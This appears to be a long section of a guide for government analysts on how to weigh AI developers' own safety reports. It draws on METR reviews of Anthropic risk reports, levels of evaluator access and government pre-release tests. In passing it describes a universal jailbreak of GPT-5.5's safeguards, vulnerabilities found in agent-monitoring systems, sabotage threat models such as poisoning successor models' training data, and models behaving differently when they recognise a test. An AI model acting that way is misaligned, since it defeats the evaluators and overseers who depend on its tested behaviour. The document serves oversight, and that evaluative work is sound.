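No developer produced the evidence for the row that turned out to be wrong. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta as the winner. The Record (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported that competitors "overall" found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and gave a figure of 77%. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*,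 the contest's slides, lists the equivalent figure for the semifinal, 22 of 59 flaws (37%), under aggregate results. So the 77% is almost certainly what all the finalists found between them, but Bengio and colleagues credited it to one system.

The error is larger in the box of key points at the start of the section, where an AI agent that found 77% of the flaws ranks in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. But the DARPA final involved only seven systems, and the main text has no such ranking. The writers seem to have merged two contests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given the DARPA contest technical support and $350,000 in model credits, but this did not cause the mistake. An analyst could have found the mistake only by following the citation.

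### Common mistakes

Citing a news story for a company's claim makes the claim look more independent than it is. If Bengio and colleagues had cited a newspaper for the 80–90% figure, the reference would have had no asterisk, because their rule covers only papers that companies publish or mostly write. Anthropic should still be recorded as the party that produced the observation. An analyst can usually spot the problem by checking whether the story quotes anyone outside the company who saw the evidence. If it doesn't, and it appeared within a day or so of a company announcement, the reporter was probably relaying the announcement. News stories can also blur details. The Record put its 77% directly after the number of flaws that competitors repaired, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the share found for the share repaired.

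Claims that omit the model version tend to begin with "AI systems" or "current models". Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, and cited studies from 2023 and 2025 for the ways they fail. By early May 2026, the AI Security Institute had published a summary of a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, calling it the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The older studies may have been right about the models they tested, but readers can't tell from the sentence which models those were or when the claim might become outdated. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes an estimate from February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a year-old finding understates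 the length by a factor of nearly six.

Writers also turn "the developer reports" into "models can" or "attackers have", usually in summaries, which are what ministers read. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues properly wrote that "one AI developer reported" the largely automated intrusion. In the box, they call the same event a "real-world incident" without mentioning who reported it. Similarly, the "security researchers" who found the malware that contacts an AI service worked for Google. The sign of this problem is a missing name, which writers can restore with wording such as "Anthropic reported in November 2025 that...".

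The section on biological weapons has a more serious example. Bengio and colleagues wrote that in a "real-world uplift study" general-purpose AI systems gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. The study was Anthropic's planning trial, which tested only one company's models. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found no such trial at the other six. "Uplift" means the extra help people get from AI beyond what the internet gives them, and Bengio and colleagues use "real-world" for any study that measures it with human participants. Most readers would picture a laboratory, but the participants only wrote plans. Anthropic itself called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations.

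Anthropic had also tried laboratory work. In a 2024 pilot with eight participants, some carried out basic procedures with Claude's help and others with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift, although everyone did surprisingly well. The pilot was too small to settle anything, but a reader who took "real-world" literally would have wanted to know about it.

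A company's precaution can also be misreported as a finding. OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological and chemical capability to gpt-5-thinking, one of the GPT-5 models, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The claim to enter in the table is that OpenAI could not rule out that possibility. Bengio and colleagues kept that distinction, but someone writing a press release about their assessment might not.

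Finally, an assessor may treat an unreleased model as the released one. Developers test many intermediate versions, or snapshots, and a published score may come from one that was never released. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 in its planning trial and thought it was probably less capable than the final model. For one of its virology tests, it published the best results across several snapshots. The usual signs are words such as "snapshot", "early version" and "helpful-only" (Anthropic's term for a model without safeguards), often in a caption or footnote.

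There is no standard way to adjust a score for one version of a model so that it applies to another. A score for a helpful-only version may overstate what an ordinary user can get from the released model, but in one of Anthropic's virology tests, the final models scored higher than the helpful-only versions. An assessor who uses a result for one version to make a claim about another should name both and ask the developer what changed between them.

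## Reading the reports that developers write about themselves

Many rows in a claim table will trace back to a system card or risk report that a developer wrote about its own models. Analysts need these documents, and some are careful work. But the developer wants to use or sell the model, so a reader needs to know how the developer reached its conclusions and what such documents tend to leave out.

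### How a company produces them

A system card usually starts from the developer's safety policy. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each company lists the abilities it worries about, such as help with biological weapons, and describes thresholds at which it will add safeguards. When a new model is nearly ready, staff test one or more snapshots of it and the company decides whether it has reached any threshold. The company then writes up the results, removes what it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive, and publishes the rest.

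A risk report argues for a conclusion, much as a legal brief does. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do this, such as poisoning the training data of later models. It then argued that the model was unreliable on long tasks, was bad at hiding what it had done, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

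An internal team at Anthropic reviewed a draft of the company's Summer 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, and METR read the draft without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, many of which Anthropic fixed before publishing its report. The published report was therefore better than the first draft, and a report with no outside reviewer may still contain faults that a reviewer would have caught.

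### What to ask of a report

An analyst can begin by comparing a report's list of tests with the list in the previous model's report. Developers drop a test when it is "saturated", meaning that models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer show improvement. This is reasonable, but it also removes evidence that could have ruled out a dangerous ability. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. So the analyst also needs to know what replaced a dropped test and whether the replacement could have detected the same danger.

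Readers should also check elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show the most it can do. In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might manage hour-long software tasks if testers spent heavily on it, for example by running 1,000 attempts and taking the most common answer, but Anthropic had not published a test of that kind. METR didn't think this changed the conclusion, since the method would be impractical and hour-long tasks are still far from sabotage. But a score only shows that a model can do at least that well, so readers should find out how many attempts the testers allowed, what tools they gave the model and how long they worked on improving the set-up.

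A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in early 2026, was over this problem. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected there was more, but it still agreed that the risk was very low. An analyst should ask how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and whether the developer tried to correct for that.

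Thresholds need watching because a company can change the ones it has to stay below. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, those models might have met the old threshold.

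Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague, and it listed the change in its August risk report. Still, an analyst who notes only that the models were "below the threshold" in both February and August would miss the change. Analysts can avoid this by copying the threshold's wording and its date into the claim table.

It also helps to ask what result would have made the company conclude the opposite. METR complained that the 2025 pilot report did not make clear which evidence its conclusion depended on. For instance, Anthropic cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into misbehaving as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic did better in its trial of bioweapons planning, where it decided in advance which ratios would be acceptable and which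 would be alarming.

Some of the most useful facts appear in a developer's report only if somebody asks for them. To get them, METR uses an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that a developer must confirm before METR relies on its evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI completed one for GPT-5, and that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Anthropic completed one for the pilot report, though METR could not publish the answers. METR also asked Anthropic whether training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. A government analyst could ask any developer the same questions.

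### Missing, late and thin reports

In 2025 three developers released prominent models without a safety report on the day.

| Developer and model | Released | Safety report | The company's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card in mid-April | The release was "experimental", and Google had tested the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" |
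| xAI, Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card dated 20 August | A safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google and OpenAI gave their explanations to the news site TechCrunch. Google's explanation is weak because the company had opened the "experimental" model to free users of its app within days. OpenAI's is better, since a model that adds no new abilities probably adds little new risk, but it lets the company decide which models fit that description. Hendrycks may well have been right about Grok 4, but for six weeks nobody outside xAI could see the results.

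Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also thin. It did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell whether the model had come near any of Google's thresholds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that even the fuller reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their claims. The models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies seldom explained why the models were safe despite those scores.

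Reports tied to a release leave out models that a company never releases. Anthropic does not plan to release a model it calls "Model 2", which seems to be more powerful than its top models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's August risk report covers Model 2, but only as of 15 July. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like "quite a while".

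### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. The concern is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up the development of weapons or more powerful AI so much that no one could make it safe in time. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

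Anthropic summarised the result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But only 11 of the 16 had picked the lowest answer at first. Anthropic went back to the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Four of them then agreed with the majority. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no, telling METR that the respondent "was clearly answering something different".

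METR called the published sentence inaccurate. It said that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

The missing answer is probably a less serious problem than the 50% cutoff. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 45% chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance. If all fifteen had believed there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague within three months, Anthropic could have published the same result. For a claim of "very low" risk, METR wanted an answer such as "<1%", or a space for any percentage.

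Anthropic also wrote the questionnaire in a way that may have encouraged low answers. In the title and opening lines, it told employees that the questionnaire would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level of Anthropic's policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, so it did not correct anyone who had misread the question in a way that implied less. METR rated the wording and the follow-ups as minor issues. It saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed employees hard.

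Even a perfect questionnaire would have been limited by people's poor judgment of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR also disputed Anthropic's inference that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, while humans only chose the direction.

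METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. A government assessing a model before release has no such record of public use, so METR's agreement is weak support for trusting a report of the same quality about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

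Anthropic committed to adding the missing answer and the word "modest," which it had left out when describing the improvements in the survey question. METR published two reviews, one of the original risk report and one that took the expected corrections into account, and recommended that people read the review of the original. An analyst who read only the corrected report would not learn how Anthropic had first presented the survey.

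### The August 2026 risk report

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their makers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of Anthropic's report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the company's internal version. They could judge its reasoning but had little means of checking the observations behind it.

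A subtler problem was that the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August was more definite about automated research than the private version, which METR had also read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

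METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.97 figure does not measure the company's overall speed-up. Anthropic's public sentence was a fair account of its best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure the company was.

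Anthropic's safety policy also uses a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause rather than, say, more computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

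A gap of 0.03 is tiny beside the uncertainty in any such estimate. According to Brinsa, METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 in its separate study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). "Not yet" therefore sounded much more certain than the evidence allowed. The public sentence also covered only the present, while the policy counts what Anthropic expects, so a company that measured 1.9 and expected to pass 2 within months would already have met that condition.

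METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after Axios covered the report. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at first stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

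Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", a view closer to the private report than to the public one. He accepted that the redactions in METR's study made it harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

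### Misleading without a false statement

METR found the February summaries of the survey and of Anthropic's internal monitoring "generally consistent" with the fuller information it received in private, and it did not accuse Anthropic of inventing anything. The sentence that counted a missing answer as a no came closest to being false. The other problems came from a rounded number, a questionnaire that leaned towards reassuring answers, and an omitted word.

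These faults call for different checks than Curveball's lies did. Investigators exposed him with outside facts, such as his travel records. An analyst could confirm every fact in the August sentence about research speed and still misjudge how close Anthropic was to its threshold. To avoid that mistake, the analyst needs to see the questionnaire, all the answers, and the estimate with its range.

Anthropic's sentence about its survey is better compared to the phrase "multiple sensitive sources" in the October 2002 estimate. That phrase was accurate but did not show readers how much depended on one man. Both wordings were compatible with either strong or weak evidence.

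Analysts who have only the published text can still test a claim by considering what other facts would fit the same sentence. A result "below the threshold" might be just below it or nowhere near it. A statement that "no participant believed" something depends on which answers the participants could choose. "We found no evidence" may follow a long search or a short one. If any of these possibilities is alarming, the analyst should ask the company for the underlying number and record the claim in its weaker form until the company provides it.

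Anthropic's reports may look worse than its rivals' because outsiders know more about them. The company invited METR to review the February report, gave it private documents and answered its questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but allowed it without redactions. It then gave METR extensive private data for the November review. Anthropic could have done more. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but, as The Next Web noted, had not used it. Still, outsiders can't find errors in how a company counted its survey answers if it never shares them. Ranking developers by the number of faults reviewers found would therefore penalise Anthropic for allowing the reviews.

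## Judging what the granted access allowed an evaluator to see

METR found the problems in Anthropic's reports because Anthropic let it read private versions and question staff. Many outside testers can only send tasks to a model. People call both arrangements "access", so before relying on an evaluator's conclusion, an assessor needs to know what the evaluator could see and whether that was enough to support that conclusion.

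### The parts of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its full written reasoning, and sometimes permission to train it further. White-box access lets the evaluator see everything, including the weights, training data and the developer's internal test findings.

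These levels don't show how long the evaluator had or who controlled the final report, so the table below divides access into smaller parts. The last column draws on Hurel and colleagues' security ratings for different kinds of access. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without the access, and "medium" means that the access helps an attacker but is not the main means of attack.

| Part of access | What it helps an evaluator conclude | Security risk |
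|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model the results describe | Not rated |
| Safeguards on | What an ordinary user, or one trying to get round the safeguards, can obtain | High for finding ways past the safeguards, medium for copying the model through its answers |
| Safeguards off | What the model could do for a thief, or if the safeguards failed | Not rated separately |
| Full written reasoning | Why the model failed or refused, and whether it mentioned being tested | Part of the rating for questioning a model |
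| Reading the weights | What happens inside the model as it answers | High for theft and accidental leaks |
| Changing the weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities | High for tampering, removing safeguards, weaponisation and access that outlasts the test |
| Time | How hard the testers could look | Medium for questioning that continues past the agreed period |
| Compute | How many attempts the testers could afford | Not rated as a budget; access to the servers themselves is high for stolen credentials |
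| Internal documents | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence | Training data: high for helping a rival rebuild the model. Test results: high for accidental leaks |
| Staff interviews | How the company arrived at a number, and whether its staff agree | Not rated |
| Control over publication | How much a reader can check | Not rated |

Tests with the safeguards on mainly measure how well the model refuses. Testing a version that doesn't refuse shows more about what information the model can provide, but not how hard it would be for a member of the public to get it. An assessor who wants to judge both needs both tests.

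A model's full written reasoning helps testers explain its failures. One model may fail a hacking task because it doesn't know how to exploit the flaw. Another may know how but give up because the test machine lacks a program it needs. Both get the same score, but a tester who reads the reasoning can often tell them apart, repair the test and try again. A summary of the reasoning written for customers might leave out the relevant line. Even the full text isn't a complete record of why a model acted as it did, which is one reason to want access to the weights. Hurel and colleagues cite an argument by Stephen Casper and others that testers who can only question a model may misjudge which parts of their questions caused its answers.

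The length of a test matters most when the testers find nothing. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it announced that one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Three weeks was long enough to show that weaknesses existed, but finding none in that time would have been much weaker evidence that the systems were sound, because a real attacker could spend longer.

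A lack of compute limits testers in a similar way. Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, remarked that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The figure was plainly not a measurement, but a company can afford to run many copies of a model for weeks on one problem. An outsider with a small budget may test the same model and never see what it does at that scale.

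An evaluator who reads internal documents can check a company's reasoning, but the company still produced the evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work with Anthropic. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Writing only that METR "reviewed" the report would suggest a wider check than METR made.

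### What access costs the developer

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They call their ratings indicative and considered only private evaluators, not government regulators. Google supported the project, though the paper's views are not necessarily Google's. A government institute may have better security than a small non-profit, but it is probably a more attractive target for foreign spies, so the ratings are only a starting point for government testers.

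They judged permission to change a model's weights the riskiest kind of access, and overall they rated questioning a model and seeing its test results among the least risky. Developers have a strong security reason to withhold weights. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The security case for refusing an extra two weeks of questioning is much weaker. Access to a model's full reasoning falls somewhere between, since a rival could use it to train a copy. A developer that refuses a request on security grounds should be able to say which of these risks it means.

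Evaluators face a risk of attack even when they hold nothing very sensitive. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

Some of the security precautions that Hurel and colleagues recommend would also affect what an evaluator can learn. They suggest that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions, that developers look for suspicious patterns in the questions, and that evaluators receive only what they need to know. These precautions are sensible, but a developer who reads the logs learns how the evaluator tests and could prepare the next model for those tests. If the developer also decides what the evaluator needs to know, the evaluator may never hear about a document that would have changed its conclusions. An assessor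 should therefore ask which precautions applied and who ran them.

There is no agreed standard for how much access is enough. Hurel and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promises evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" without defining "sufficient". The only workable test is to compare the access with the particular claim it is meant to support.

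### Government tests of unreleased models

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published reports on two models they had jointly tested before release. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. The report on OpenAI's o1 came out on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release.

The American institute gave both models the same 40 public hacking challenges. Claude solved 13, one fewer than the best of the older comparison models. OpenAI's o1 solved 18, including three that none of the comparison models had solved. The institutes also tested both models on biology and on software and AI development. They tried to get around Claude's built-in safeguards and succeeded in most cases.

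The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources and might have reached other conclusions with more. The tests suggest that o1 was somewhat better at hacking challenges than the models already on sale, while Claude was about level with them. The results can't show that either model lacked a particular capability, and a difference of one challenge in 40 could easily be chance.

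AISI's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more demanding than the 2024 challenges because it simulated an attack with many linked steps instead of setting separate puzzles. The model completed the attack, but no one was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 could break into a well-defended company.

AISI also examined the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. An assessor can cite AISI on the model's abilities and the failure of the earlier safeguards, but not as having confirmed the safeguards on the released product. A phrase like "tested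 by AISI before release" can wrongly suggest that it did.

Developers sometimes share more than the model. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with voluntarily providing in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that they had not made public. A tester who knows how a filter works can target its weak points, so their failure to break it is stronger evidence that the filter works than the same failure by a tester who was guessing. Outsiders have fewer American results to compare because CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by August 2026.

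### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In a study published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. No test of a finished model could have answered that, so the study went far beyond questioning one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic and interviewed employees about 15 times. That comes to roughly half a year of one person's time, which is a lot for an outside evaluator but very little compared with the size of Anthropic's research staff.

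*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access as unprecedented. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic showed METR data on the main stages of training and how much computing power each used. It also shared benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. The dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, if the public ever does.

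Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so the scores for those models were Anthropic's own. A claim table should list Anthropic as the party that produced the observation and METR as the party that analysed it. If Anthropic had made a mistake in scoring an internal model, METR might have caught it by comparing records, but not by rerunning the test.

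METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff were not unanimous, and they gave an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The published part of the argument uses Anthropic's version of an index, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that combines scores from many benchmarks into one. METR's main analysis found that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

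Bot Mutiny also reports a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The interviews helped METR consider what was causing the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training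 run to finish, so a company's progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its staff feel they have.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Without the interviews, METR might have known that progress was faster but had much less idea why.

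Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

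Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the redacted pages described which methods had sped up its research, publishing them could have hastened the development that METR was trying to measure. But that reason applies much less to sharing them with a government that does not build frontier models and can keep secrets. A government assessor could ask to read the full version, and should say in its assessment whether it did.

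Readers who have only the published report can't infer "about twice as fast" from the index with much confidence, because the visible estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. METR used evidence that readers can't examine to narrow the range a little, and probably became much more confident as a result. Even that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain how to combine it. US analysts had a similar problem with Curveball, whose answers reached them through the BND. Unlike them, METR told its readers where its conclusions depended on evidence the readers couldn't see.

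News summaries can omit that warning. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the study found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. An assessor who relied on that summary would miss the range, the restriction to well-specified tasks and the redactions.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

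In October, while METR was still working on the study, Anthropic announced more generous terms for independent evaluators working inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that the company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

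*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms of access in more detail. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on risk. It gave up any right to block publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

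These terms are narrower than the right to redact "any non-public information" that applied to the November study. The new categories might not have allowed Anthropic to remove everything it removed from that study, though a lot depends on how broadly it reads "architecture". An assessor should therefore check the terms for each report and not assume that the October announcement covers everything METR writes about Anthropic.

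Even giving one evaluator employee-like access doesn't let others repeat its work. A second team could check METR's index calculations from published scores, but it would need Anthropic's permission to check the rest. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

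### Models that recognise a test

Even with all of this access, testers can reach the wrong conclusions if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They watch a model for a few weeks to predict what it will do afterwards, among millions of users or inside a company's own systems, and the prediction works only if the model behaves in much the same way during testing and in use.

The possibility that a model recognises a test affects some conclusions more than others. If a model completes a difficult attack in a test, it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might have held back. Good behaviour is the hardest result to interpret. A model that refuses to sabotage a fake company's computer system may be trustworthy, or it may have noticed that the company was fake.

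Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes testing by Apollo Research, an organisation that checks whether models secretly pursue their own goals. Apollo examined early versions of the model and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work, so it gave no formal assessment. That seems the right decision, and it is more useful to a government than a clean result with a caveat in a footnote.

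More documents don't settle how much it matters that a model can recognize tests. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report on the same model and other material, and METR still disagreed with the company on this question. The documents recorded what Anthropic had seen in its tests, and Anthropic found the question as hard to answer as everyone else did.

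Access to a model's full reasoning lets testers count how often it mentions being tested. A low count is only mildly reassuring, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Testers with access to the model's internal activity can also suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse, as Anthropic's researchers have tried with one of their own models. Outsiders generally can't do this without deep access to the weights, which is among the riskier kinds of access for a developer to grant. Records of what the model did in ordinary use are probably the best check, but for an unreleased model only the developer has them.

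### Signs that access was too thin

When one of the signs below applies, the assessor can ask the developer or evaluator for what is missing, or narrow the claim to what the access supports.

- The evaluator names a model but not the version, or tested a different version from the one in the claim.
- The developer changed the model or its safeguards after the test, and nobody tested the change.
- The claim is about what a model could do without safeguards, but the evaluator tested it only with them on.
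- The evaluator reports that a model failed at something, but not how many hours, attempts and tools the testers had.
- The claim is about a model's honesty or intentions, and the evaluator saw only its answers or a summary of its reasoning.
- The evaluator reports good behaviour without saying how often the model seemed to recognise the test.
- The assessment credits an evaluator with measuring something when the evaluator analysed the developer's own figures.
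- The developer could refuse requests or choose which staff to make available, and the evaluator doesn't say whether this affected the work.
- The developer could redact the report, and the evaluator doesn't say whether it did so or whether the conclusions depend on what it removed.
- The conclusion is much more precise than the published evidence allows, and the assessor has not seen the rest.

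## When access depends on keeping the developer's goodwill

An evaluator with too little access can ask the developer for more, but the developer can refuse, and an evaluator that complains in public may get even less next time. Intelligence services have worked under similar conditions for decades, because much of what they know comes from foreign services that could stop sharing information.

### How intelligence liaison works

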